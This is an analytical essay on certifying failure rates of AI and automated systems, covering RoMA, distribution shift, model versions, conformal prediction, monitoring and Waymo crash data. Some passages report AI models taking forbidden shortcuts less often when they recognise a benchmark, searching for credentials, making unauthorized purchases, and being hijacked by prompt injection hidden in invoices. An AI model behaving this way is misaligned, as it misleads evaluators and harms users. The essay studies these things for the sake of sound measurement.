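In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose a way to certify very low failure rates without access to a model's internals. A public authority sets a tolerable failure probability and the range of inputs it applies to. Levy and Perl compare this to setting a speed limit, which also means accepting some deaths. The maker then tests whether the product stays within the limit. Levy and Perl are right to separate the decision about acceptable harm from the measurement, and outsiders could check the result against a published number, but there is a problem with the measurement.

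RoMA, a method that Levy and Katz published in 2021, estimates how often a network fails on slightly altered inputs. The tester takes an input that the network classifies correctly, such as a photograph of a pedestrian, and makes many slightly altered copies. For each copy, the tester records the network's highest confidence in any wrong label. A copy is a failure if this score exceeds a threshold, such as 0.6. RoMA fits a normal distribution to the scores and uses it to estimate how often they would exceed the threshold. In Levy and Katz's example, 10,000 altered images had an average score of 0.499 and a standard deviation of 0.059. The threshold of 0.6 is about 1.7 standard deviations above the average, which gives a failure probability of about 4%. A second tool, gRoMA, averages the results for many inputs and uses Hoeffding's inequality to add a margin for chance.

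The calculation requires normally distributed scores, which Levy and Katz found for fewer than 13% of 10,000 test images. For the rest, RoMA applies a transformation meant to make the scores normal, and it gives no result if the transformed scores still fail a test of normality.

Passing that test gives little evidence about a failure rate of 10<sup>−9</sup>. On a normal curve, this rate corresponds to a threshold six standard deviations above the average, while the highest of 10,000 scores is usually only about four above it, so the tester has no data beyond that point. If one altered image in a million triggered some unrelated fault, a sample of 10,000 would miss it 99% of the time, and RoMA could report a rate of 10<sup>−9</sup> when the true rate was 1,000 times as high. Levy and Perl acknowledge that sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness, and that an unsafe system could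 be certified as a result.

Small estimation errors matter even if the scores are normal. Levy and Katz describe sampling a few hundred points. With 400 points, the estimated standard deviation can easily be 7% too low, which would make a reported rate of 10<sup>−9</sup> more than ten times too low. Jones and colleagues got poor results from a normal curve, which is another reason for caution, although they used different scores and did not test them for normality first.

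Levy and Perl cite two accuracy checks from the work of Levy, Ashrov and Katz. On networks small enough for exact counting, RoMA's results were within 1% of the exact ones. The other check used sentences with random typing errors, and the testers computed the true figures by brute force. RoMA estimated that the model would classify 94.44% of the altered sentences correctly in one case and 93.94% in another, and the true figures were 94.61% and 93.84%. These are good estimates of failure rates near 6%, but a tester can measure such rates by counting failures. An error of 0.17 percentage points is 1.7 million times as large as a failure rate of 10<sup>−9</sup>. The checks therefore give no reason to trust RoMA at the rates for which a maker would need it.

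The scores for typing errors often fail the normality test, and Levy and Perl accept that RoMA can't certify a product in that case. One of their remedies is to redefine the range of inputs until the scores become normal, for example by replacing words with similar words instead of adding typing errors. This undermines the first stage of their proposal. If an authority includes typing errors because users make them, a certificate about similar words doesn't show how well the product handles those errors.

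Their main example is an emergency braking system for cars, with a tolerable failure rate of 10<sup>−9</sup> per hour. They divide the disturbances to its camera into glare, scratches on the lens and sensor noise, and weight the failure rate under each disturbance by how often that disturbance occurs. They report no measured failure rate and leave a full test on a real system for future work. Even so, they conclude that the procedure yields "a concrete, auditable certificate" for the braking system.

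Such a certificate could be badly misleading. The procedure starts only from images the network classifies correctly, so a network that missed 1% of pedestrians in perfectly clear images could still pass. The units don't match either, because the limit is per hour and the test result is per altered image. A camera that takes ten images a second takes 36,000 an hour, so if any one misread image could cause a crash, the failure rate per image would have to be below about 3 × 10<sup>−14</sup>. A real braking system would probably compare several images before acting, but then the tester would have to measure how often it misreads several in a row.

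Levy and Perl say that a developer can use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate in advance how many samples a limit of 10<sup>−9</sup> requires at 99% confidence. They don't give the number. For a margin of *t*, the inequality requires

*n* = ln(100) / (2*t*²) = 4.605 / (2 × 10<sup>−18</sup>) ≈ 2.3 × 10<sup>18</sup>

A computer that tested a million images a second would need about 73,000 years, and each image also needs its own set of altered copies. The margin would cover only sampling error in the choice of images, not error in the fitted curves. Counting failures directly would take 4.6 billion trials without a failure at the same confidence level. That is still too many for most products, but it is 500 million times fewer, and the method doesn't assume that anything is normally distributed.

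## Products and conditions that change after the test

A limit on the failure rate still holds after the test only if the product's chance of failing on each kind of input and how often customers send each kind both stay the same. Clean runs, reweighted samples and simulations all depend on these two conditions, and the maker of the document-reading assistant can't keep either one fixed for long.

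### Changes in the inputs

Statisticians call a change in the mix of inputs *distribution shift*, and even a small one can push a product's error rate above the guaranteed limit. The assistant that does badly on handwritten forms stays just within its limit when those forms make up 1% of documents. If their share rises to 3%, it makes about two serious errors per 1,000 documents.

The company can allow for such changes in advance. If no kind of document becomes more than *c* times as common as in the test, and the assistant does as well on each kind as before, the overall failure rate can't rise by more than a factor of *c*. A test that supports a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000 therefore still supports one of at most 1 in 500 as long as no kind more than doubles its share. The test doesn't limit the failure rate on kinds of document it didn't include. If these make up 2% of later documents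 and the assistant fails on all of them, the overall failure rate could be as high as 2.1%, even if the rate on the rest is still at most 1 in 1,000.

A well-known example is a model from Epic, a maker of hospital records software, that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) checked its scores against the records of 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 7% of which involved sepsis. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without. Random guessing scores 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. At the alarm setting the team studied, the model missed 67% of sepsis cases, although it raised an alarm in 18% of all stays. Epic and the Michigan team defined sepsis differently, so the change of patients may not explain the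 whole gap.

About 12% of the model's sepsis alarms were correct, but that share would be different at a hospital with a different sepsis rate, even if the model worked equally well there. The model flagged 33% of sepsis cases and raised no alarm in 83% of other stays. In a hospital where only 2% of patients have sepsis, the same two rates would make about 4% of alarms correct.

Language models can react to much smaller changes. Levy and Perl cite research in which minor formatting changes made models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests at rates of 5% to 20%.

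### New versions

A new version can be better overall but worse in one respect. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation using 54,218 past coding tasks from the company's staff. A monitoring model flagged serious misbehavior in 34 of the tasks for GPT-6 Astra and in 73 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but flags for searching for login credentials became more common. A manufacturer that had used the old model's rate of such searches to guarantee the new model would have promised too much.

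The failure rate can also change while the model stays the same. OpenAI tested both models in simulated workplaces designed to provoke mistakes such as unauthorized purchases. GPT-5.6 Sol caused unintended outcomes in 18.8% of cases, but in 8.0% with instructions on when to ask for the user's approval. For the purpose of measuring a failure rate, a vendor who rewrites those instructions has changed the product.

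A product name may cover two models. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 passed some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The testing firm Artificial Analysis saw this on roughly 8% of its tasks, mostly science questions, and published a single score that combined both models' answers. Another firm, Vals AI, published two sets of scores, one that included the older model's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. It found that Fable 5 refused nearly all questions on biology and cybersecurity, so a biology laboratory could be relying mainly on Opus 4.8 while reading scores published under Fable 5's name.

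Suppose a customer of the document-reading assistant has a one-year warranty of at most one serious error per 1,000 documents, and after six months the vendor replaces the model without notice. The warranty still applies, but the vendor tested only the old version. If the old version made 0.5 serious errors per 1,000 documents and the new one makes 1.4, the average for the year is 0.95. The vendor has met the warranty, although the customer has spent six months using a product that exceeds the limit. Applying the limit to each version separately would prevent this, provided the vendor recorded which version read each document.

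Old evidence can still count if the company can show how little has changed. The new version's failures consist of those it shares with the old version and those it has added, so

*p*<sub>new</sub> ≤ *p*<sub>old</sub> + P(the new version fails where the old one did not)

The company can run both versions on 30,000 fresh documents and have software compare the outputs. The new version can add a failure only where its output differs from the old version's, so people need to check only those documents. Suppose there are 200 of them, and the new version made no serious errors on them. Then, at 97.5% confidence, added failures affect at most 0.012% of documents. The original test, which found no serious errors in 2,995 documents, limits the old version's failure rate to 0.123% at the same confidence. The sum, 0.135%, is an upper limit on the new version's failure rate at 95% confidence, and it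 required 200 manual checks instead of another 2,995.

These additions accumulate with each update, so the company will eventually need a full test. The method also saves little for a chatbot, because two versions rarely write the same reply.

### Users and attackers

People change how they use a product once they know how well it works. Suppose the assistant fails on 1 document in 1,000, and a clerk who checks its entries catches 80% of the errors. One document in 5,000 then leads to a wrong payment. After months of seeing few errors, the clerk checks less carefully and catches only 20%. Although the assistant's failure rate hasn't changed, one document in 1,250 now leads to a wrong payment, four times as many as before.

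As trust in a product grows, new people also start using it, and people use it for harder tasks. The drivers who started using BYD's automated parking only after the company promised to cover losses had presumably not trusted the system before, perhaps because they park in tighter spaces. Accident counts from earlier users might not apply to them.

Attackers are a harder problem because they look for the inputs that random sampling almost never includes. Suppose a specific piece of hidden text on an invoice makes the assistant enter the wrong payee. Ordinary customers might send such an invoice once in ten million documents, which adds almost nothing to the failure rate, but a fraudster who discovers the text can put it on every invoice. The average failure rate in ordinary use therefore does not limit how often the fraudster succeeds. Levy and Perl's certificate excludes deliberate attacks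 because its method treats failures as random events.

In *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks in one of OpenAI's own tests. The security firm Gray Swan used 1,810 selected attacks and reported an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed against Astra, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

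The 8.5% figure isn't enough to calculate how often an attacker would succeed within 100 attempts. The rate would still be 8.5% if attacks always worked in some situations and never in others, but it would be 45% if every attempt had the same independent chance of success. An attacker who learns from each failure might succeed more often than that. A guarantee against attack therefore has to state the number of attempts and the attacker's skill, knowledge and tools, and even then it covers only attackers like those in the test.

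### Recognition of tests

Many language models can tell a test from real use, which matters if they behave differently in the two. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models which of 746 transcripts came from tests and which from real use. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest in its family. Because the models were asked, these figures don't show how often a model considers the question unprompted, or whether its answer affects what it does.

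Models sometimes mention, unprompted, that they may be in a test. In OpenAI's simulated coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested Astra for deception and sabotage and found such remarks in 41.1% of runs at one setting and 50.6% at the highest setting. It concluded that the low rates of misbehavior it saw were not substantial evidence about the model in either direction. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognize the test.

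The evidence on whether AI models behave differently in tests than in use is mixed. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave 35 open models harmful requests with different introductions. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of plain requests, 13.2% of requests whose introduction said that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% of those whose introduction said that the situation was real. Nayan and colleagues conclude that safety benchmarks make models look safer than they are in use. Their averages don't show this, because the models were at least as cautious when told that the situation was real as when told that a grader would assess them. But some models reacted strongly to the introductions, including one that complied 30 percentage points more often when the request was described as hypothetical.

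*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a larger shift in a small experiment. In a task that offered a forbidden shortcut, Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when a line at the start of the prompt identified the task as part of a benchmark. The line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The result comes from one artificial task and a few days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative. If it holds more widely, a test that models recognise as a test could understate a failure rate by a factor of about five.

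Developers' own reports leave the size of the effect unclear. Anthropic wrote of Claude Sonnet 5, an earlier model, that awareness of tests had "shown only modest behavioral effects". For Claude Mythos 5.2, the company used tools that read a model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that these tools linked recognition of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. The company did not estimate whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. OpenAI came closer to measuring the effect when it compared Astra with its predecessor. It left out every task in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This supports the comparison, but it does not give a failure rate for real use, and a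 model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

Adding test prompts doesn't solve the problem of a model behaving differently under test. Kaur points out that if a model settles on one way of behaving once it infers that it is being tested, all its answers depend on that choice. Many answers then give the tester little more information than a few would, as with 25 invoices in the same layout. A test that ends at approval cannot bound the failure rate of a system that acts differently afterwards.

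### Conformal prediction

Some methods give a guarantee for each new output without assuming that the model is accurate. In *conformal prediction*, the product gives a list of possible answers that is long enough to include the right one with a stated probability.

Suppose the assistant has to identify the payee on an invoice. It scores every name in the customer's records, with higher scores for worse fits. The company collects 999 invoices with known payees and notes the score of the right name on each. The highest of these scores becomes the threshold. For a new invoice, the assistant lists every name that scores at or below the threshold.

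The right name is missing only if its score is higher than all 999 others. If the new invoice and the 999 old ones are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of the 1,000 is equally likely, the new one has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of scoring highest. In general, with *n* old invoices and an accepted error rate of *α*, the threshold is the *k*-th smallest score, where *k* is (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*) rounded up.

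That 1 in 1,000 is an average over all the sets of invoices the company might have collected. For the set it did collect, the miss rate is above 1 in 1,000 with probability 0.999<sup>999</sup>, or 37%. To be 95% confident that the miss rate is no higher than 1 in 1,000, the company needs 2,995 invoices, the same number as in the zero-failure test, because the formula is the same. The advantage of conformal prediction is that the assistant can give a long list when it is unsure, instead of giving one wrong name.

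The guarantee also applies only to the average over all invoices. If the company pays automatically whenever the list has a single name, and half of all invoices get such a list, every miss could fall in that half, making its error rate 1 in 500. The error rate for handwritten invoices could be even higher. The argument for the guarantee fails once customers' documents change, because new invoices are then no longer exchangeable with the old ones.

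### Reweighting and limits on use

If the company knows how the mix of documents has changed, it can reweight its old test results to match. A weighted form of conformal prediction works in a similar way. The new limit on the error rate is valid as long as the assistant does as well on each kind of document as before, but it can be much higher than the old one. If the assistant made no errors in a test of 3,000 documents, 30 of them handwritten, the limit for handwritten documents alone is 9.5%. When their share of use grows from 1% to 20%, the limit for the whole mix rises from 0.1% to about 1.9%.

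The company can instead refuse documents that the test didn't cover well. If a filter removes 90% of handwritten forms before the assistant reads them, the failure rate on the remaining documents falls from 0.995 to about 0.55 per 1,000. The promise then applies only to accepted documents, and customers have to process the rest themselves. The filter also needs testing, since it may not recognise an unexpected kind of document.

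Limits on what a product may do are often more useful against attackers, because they don't depend on recognising the attack. If a person must approve every payment to a new payee, hidden text on an invoice can't by itself trigger a payment to a stranger. Such a rule protects customers only if ordinary code enforces it. When OpenAI instead instructed GPT-5.6 Sol to ask for approval, unauthorized transactions fell from 38.0% of cases in its adversarial tests but still occurred in 7.4%.

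### Monitoring and retesting

After release, the company can check a random sample of documents every day and decide whether to raise an alarm using a rule fixed in advance. One such rule keeps a score that starts at 1. The company multiplies the score by 3 for each checked document with a serious error and by 0.998 for each one without. These factors compare a failure rate of 3 in 1,000 with the promised 1 in 1,000. The company raises the alarm if the score ever reaches 20, for example if the fifth error comes at the 1,200th checked document.

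If the failure rate stays at or below 1 in 1,000, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the monitoring lasts. By contrast, an ordinary test repeated every week would eventually produce a false alarm.

The rule doesn't prevent harm that occurs before the alarm. If the failure rate is 3 in 1,000 from the start, the alarm comes after 2,300 to 3,200 checked documents on average. At 100 checks a day, that takes about four weeks. If the product processes a million documents a day, customers would have received about 84,000 serious errors by then, compared with 28,000 at the promised limit. If the rate rises only after a long good period, the alarm takes longer because the score has fallen far below 1. Engineers can reset the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1, but then a false alarm is certain eventually.

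Monitoring also requires someone to find out which outputs were wrong, which can be difficult when people act on them. If doctors treat every patient flagged by a sepsis model, they may prevent some of the cases the model correctly predicted, and the records will show those predictions as false alarms. A company that can't check outputs quickly can still track the mix of inputs. This would reveal a rise in handwritten forms but not a fault in a new version of the product.

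A full retest gives a new limit for the current version, at full cost each time. A company that wants all 12 monthly limits in a year to hold at once needs longer tests, as it does when it makes separate promises for ten kinds of form. For the 12 monthly limits, each version needs a test with 5,478 clean documents.

A failed retest doesn't prove that the original limit was wrong, because even an assistant with half the permitted failure rate will usually fail a zero-failure test by chance. Levy and Perl therefore go too far when they say that a retest with the same failure limit and the same range of inputs "either confirms or defeats the original certificate". Such a retest can also miss a problem if customers have since begun to send other kinds of document.

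## The driverless car record: test requirements against miles driven

In 2016, two researchers calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel without killing anyone to show they were as safe as human drivers. Waymo's driverless taxis have since driven about that far, but their record includes a death.

### RAND's calculation

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, began with the 32,719 people who died on US roads in 2013, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles. They treated each mile as a trial and applied the formula for a run with no failures. If *F* is the death rate per mile and *C* is the confidence level, the number of miles needed is

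*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *F*)

For *C* = 95% and *F* = 1.09 × 10<sup>−8</sup>, this comes to 275 million miles, in line with the rule of three. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

Measuring the death rate takes many more miles than putting a limit on it. With *x* deaths, the 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96/√*x* of the estimated rate in each direction. To get within 20%, testers need 96 deaths, which takes 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Showing that the cars have a lower death rate than human drivers is harder still if the difference is small. If the cars' true rate is 20% lower, a test of 5 billion miles has a 50% chance of showing it, and testers need 11 billion miles for an 80% chance.

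| What the test must show at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, after a clean run | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate measured to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate below the human one, if truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A much safer car needs far fewer test miles than the last row lists. If its death rate were 80% below the human rate, a test of 578 million miles that allowed two deaths would be enough, and the car would pass 87% of the time.

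Kalra and Paddock concluded that no company could drive such distances before putting its cars into service. Waymo had not done so when it opened its public service in Phoenix in 2020, and its cars drove 74,000 miles there without a human driver that year. Nearly all the evidence about their crash rate has come from cars already in service.

### Waymo's crash rates

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. At Waymo's reported pace of more than 4 million miles a week, it passed 275 million in early July.

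Waymo compares its crashes with those that police recorded for human drivers on similar streets in the same counties. The counts below are derived from its published percentages. The intervals use the exact Poisson method, which is standard for counts of rare events, and treat the human rate as known.

| Worst result of the crash | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo rate per million miles (95% interval) | Human rate | Reduction (95% interval) |
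|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.67 (0.58–0.78) | 3.77 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.29 (0.23–0.37) | 1.61 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.01 (0.002–0.03) | 0.21 | 95% (85–99%) |

These intervals account only for chance in the number of Waymo's crashes. The human injury rate includes a correction for injury crashes not reported to the police, which are 32% of the total by a federal estimate. Without the correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%, which is outside the interval. Most of the remaining uncertainty is therefore about the human drivers, and more Waymo miles won't reduce it.

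The figures include crashes that other people caused. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 crashes that injured someone or set off an airbag, and in 48 of them another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind.

### Deaths

Waymo's count includes at least two fatal crashes. NBC Bay Area described a San Francisco collision in January 2025 as the first fatal crash involving a driverless car. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, near Phoenix, rode into the back of a Waymo that was turning into a parking lot, and another car then hit him. A third death, in Dallas, came after the count ended and outside its five areas. According to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026), a car knocked a man into a Waymo in the opposite lane.

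Waymo doesn't publish a separate figure for deaths because it considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant result. Its three crashes with a serious injury or a death should include both known fatal crashes, so at most one more could have been fatal, unless Waymo is still waiting for a police report.

The 275-million-mile requirement assumes no fatal crashes, and the cars have had two. With two, they would need 578 million miles to support an upper limit of 1.09 per 100 million miles. The 271.3 million miles they have driven support a limit of 2.3.

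But the national death rate is a poor benchmark for Waymo. It includes motorways, and it counts people killed, while Waymo counts its own vehicles in crashes. If two cars collide and one person dies, two vehicles have been in a fatal crash. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), provides a closer match. In the urban areas where Waymo operated from 2021 to 2024, excluding motorways, 4,895 human-driven vehicles were in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles. That is 2.2 per 100 million miles, or about six vehicles over Waymo's distance.

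If Waymo's cars had the same fatal crash rate as those human drivers, the chance of two or fewer fatal crashes would be about 6%, so the result just misses the usual 95% standard. With a third fatal crash, the chance of a count that low would be 15%. About 20% of the human drivers' crashes, but none of Waymo's, happened where the speed limit was above 45 miles an hour. Crashes are deadlier at high speed, so a fair benchmark for Waymo's streets is probably below six fatal crashes. The record suggests, but doesn't establish, that Waymo's cars have a lower fatal crash rate than human drivers.

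Serious injuries and deaths combined have fallen by 95%, but deaths alone may not have. If they had, the expected number of fatal crashes would be about 0.3, and the chance of two or more would be only 4%. The two fatal crashes observed are too few to rule out a 95% fall in deaths, but they are a good reason not to include that figure in a guarantee.

### The insurance institute's study

Teoh and colleagues also compared less serious crashes. Until June 2025, federal rules required operators of driverless cars to report even the slightest contact, while human drivers often don't tell the police about real damage. The researchers read descriptions of 736 crashes involving several companies' automated cars and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one, ignoring damage to expensive sensors. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159, of which 64 involved Waymo cars with no human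 driver.

These Waymo cars had 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 crashes per million miles. The human rate was 4.06, so the ratio is 0.32, a reduction of 68%. The human drivers had about 900,000 crashes, so nearly all the statistical uncertainty comes from Waymo's 64. The logarithm of a count of 64 has a standard error of about 1/√64, or 0.125. Multiplying and dividing the ratio by *e*<sup>1.96 × 0.125</sup>, or 1.28, gives a 95% interval of 0.25 to 0.40, a reduction of between 60% and 75%.

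Los Angeles counts heavily in the human average, although Waymo had driven little there. Weighting the human rates by Waymo's own mileage in each city lowers the reduction only from 68% to 67%, though the cities differ a good deal.

| City | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 131 | 76% lower | 66% to 84% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 38 | 35% lower | 4% to 58% lower |
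| Los Angeles | 6 | 21 | 71% lower | 37% to 89% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 1.9 | 4% higher | 87% lower to 274% higher |

A buyer can learn almost nothing from the Austin figure, because one fewer crash would have made it 48% lower. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles there and reports 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

The study's result depends heavily on how the researchers graded the crashes. Waymo's driverless cars were in 372 of the 736 crashes, and the researchers were confident that 25 of these were worth reporting. They graded another 39 as "maybe" and rejected 308. Counting only the 25 would make Waymo's rate 88% lower than the human one, and counting all 372 would make it 83% higher. But the two rates would be equal only if the researchers had wrongly rejected about 139 of the 308, or 45%. As a check, they looked at the crashes they had rejected across all companies and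 found signs of police involvement in 16%. If they had wrongly rejected that share of Waymo's crashes, its rate would still be about 44% lower than the human one.

### Two results for San Francisco

For San Francisco, Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, while the IIHS figure is 35%. The gap is partly because the 35% covers all crashes worth reporting, including those with only property damage. For injury crashes alone, Teoh and colleagues found a 76% reduction.

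The property-damage figures for the San Francisco area may also be incomplete. Police records there show injuries in 53% of human drivers' crashes, compared with 29% in Phoenix. Arizona requires a report at $300 of damage and California at $1,000, which explains some of the gap. Police around San Francisco probably record fewer minor crashes, which would make human drivers there look safer than they are.

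The rest of the gap comes mainly from the benchmark. Teoh and colleagues found 1.27 human injury crashes per million miles across the whole urban area, which includes Oakland and other surrounding places, although Waymo then drove mostly in San Francisco itself. Waymo uses a benchmark of 6.71, which gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most and corrects for unreported injuries. Those parts tend to be dense and to have more crashes. The same correction for unreported injuries raises the IIHS rate of 1.27 only to about 1.9. Compared with 1.9, Waymo's latest injury rate in the area would be 64% lower, not 90%.

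Waymo's approach is better in principle, because a fair comparison needs the same mix of streets. Its cars do better on either benchmark, but Waymo's benchmark is 3.6 times as high as the corrected IIHS one, so the 90% figure is much less certain than its statistical interval suggests.

### Human drivers, empty cars and mapped streets

Both benchmarks include drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Teoh and colleagues say that beating such an average does not make a car "safe", and that it is equally legitimate to ask how the car compares with how well a person could drive. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on today's roads, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive.

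A stricter benchmark matters most for deaths. Kalra and Paddock report that alcohol was a factor in 41% of fatal crashes. Excluding those would cut the expected number over Waymo's distance from six to about 3.5, and two would then not be unusually low. Limiting the comparison to newer cars makes less difference. In a study of insurance claims by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models.

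Another objection is that an empty car has no occupants who could be injured. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California in the third quarter of 2026 had no rider aboard. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 cars that crashed were empty, and 81% of the empty cars' crashes caused only property damage, compared with 55% for occupied cars.

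But empty cars can't explain the whole reduction. Even if half of Waymo's 271.3 million miles were driven empty and all 183 injury crashes happened in the other half, the rate for occupied cars would be 1.35 per million miles, still 64% below the human benchmark. Waymo also points out that its airbags open whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes in which an airbag opened have fallen by as much as those with an injury.

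Quartz (2026) reports that analysts also object that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has mapped in advance. This doesn't make the comparison unfair, because the human benchmark covers similar streets, but it limits the conclusions to those conditions. None of the areas has much snow, and Waymo leaves out motorways because it has driven too little on them. In Atlanta, Waymo's injury rate is 87% below the benchmark, which is some evidence that the cars' performance carries over to a new city, but it doesn't show how they would perform in snow.

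A car can also cause a crash between other vehicles. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo onto a motorway that its software was not yet cleared to use, and it stopped in a traffic lane. A driver trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Waymo's comparison includes only crashes in which something touches its car, so it leaves this one out. Police records also leave out human-driven cars that weren't touched, which keeps the comparison even. But a driverless car that often stops in dangerous places could cause many crashes that appear in neither figure.

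### One count for many versions

Waymo changed its software while accumulating these miles. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) for a January collision lists version 10 of the driving system, and the one for a June collision lists version 11. The 271.3 million miles were therefore driven by a series of products, most of which are no longer on the road.

Waymo says that splitting the record by version would leave too few miles for firm conclusions. This is clearly right for deaths. Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles between the end of March and the end of June 2026. If a single version had driven them all without a fatal crash, the 95% upper limit would be 6 per 100 million miles, nearly three times the human rate in the IIHS data.

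The argument is weak for injuries. At Waymo's average rate, 50 million miles would produce about 34 injury crashes, giving a 95% interval of roughly 0.47 to 0.95 injury crashes per million miles. That is easily precise enough to show that a version is better than the human benchmark of 3.77. Waymo could publish injury rates for each major version, and anyone buying a guarantee about the current version should ask for them.

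Before it releases a new version, Waymo relies on other evidence, which it sets out in a *safety case*, a structured argument that the car is acceptably safe for its intended use. Waymo describes the crash record as a check on that process after release.

### The school-bus recall

In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars in Austin kept driving past stopped school buses. According to Humanoid Liability, a website that tracks such incidents, the cars detected the buses and slowed or stopped, but then set off again while the buses' stop arms were still out and children were present. Waymo updated the software on 17 November. By 1 December, the school district had counted 20 citations since the start of the school year, the latest after the update. Waymo recalled the software that month.

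Austin is one of the cities where Waymo's record looks best, with no serious injuries in 21 million miles. Illegal passes of stopped school buses hardly affect that record, because most of them hurt nobody. Suppose a car meets a stopped school bus once every 10,000 miles, passes it illegally one time in ten, and hits a child on one illegal pass in 10,000. It would then hit a child once in a billion miles, and 271.3 million miles would probably include no such crash. But a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week would pass 40 buses illegally every week, and a count of crashes would leave out those failures when nobody was hit. If a Waymo car did hit a child, the courts would have to decide how far a good average helped the company.

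About 100 staged encounters with school buses would almost certainly reveal a fault this common, but showing that a repair has worked takes many more. To support a claim that its cars illegally pass no more than one school bus in 1,000, Waymo would need 2,995 encounters without a violation. Its fleet would take about seven and a half weeks to have that many on the road, at 400 a week. The 20th citation came only two weeks after the update.

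## Accuracy claims, contract warranties and insured performance

Suppose the maker of the document-reading assistant finds eight serious errors in 10,000 test documents. Its marketing staff round this to "99.9% accurate" for the website, its sales staff put the same figure in a contract, and an insurer agrees to pay if the assistant's accuracy falls below it. The company needs different evidence for each use of the figure.

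### Evidence before advertising

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US law against deceptive advertising, expects a company to have evidence for an objective claim before publishing it. The FTC (1984) explained in a policy statement that such a claim implies that the advertiser has a *reasonable basis* for it. A company without one breaks the law even if later evidence shows that the claim is true, though that evidence may persuade the FTC not to bring a case.

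An advertiser that writes "tests prove" must have the tests. For other claims, the FTC decides how much evidence is enough by considering the type of claim and product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of getting evidence, and the amount of evidence that experts consider reasonable. It doesn't set a sample size or a confidence level. The advertiser also needs evidence for whatever a reasonable buyer would take the advertisement to mean, so a claim of "99.9% accurate" requires a test on documents like the buyer's own.

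### Workado's 98% accuracy claim

Workado, an Arizona company, sold a tool that was supposed to detect whether a person or an AI model had written a text. It advertised 98.3% accuracy for text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, students in Norway had built the underlying model for an undergraduate thesis. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado took its figure from the students' results on academic text, although its customers mostly submitted marketing copy and other plain prose. Workado did not run its own tests on such text.

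The students had also published results for non-academic text. Their best accuracy on a mix of human and AI writing was 74.5%, and the model recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written texts. When the FTC announced the case in April 2025, it called 53% the tool's "accuracy rate on general-purpose content", although that figure is the share of AI-written texts recognised. A tool that labelled every text as AI-written would recognise 100% of AI texts but would be useless because it would also mislabel every human text.

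The difference matters because accuracy depends on the mix of texts customers submit. If both results came from one test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the model correctly classified about 96% of the human texts. Its accuracy would then be about 92% for a customer whose texts were 10% AI-written and 57% for one whose texts were 90% AI-written, and no mix would bring it to 98%.

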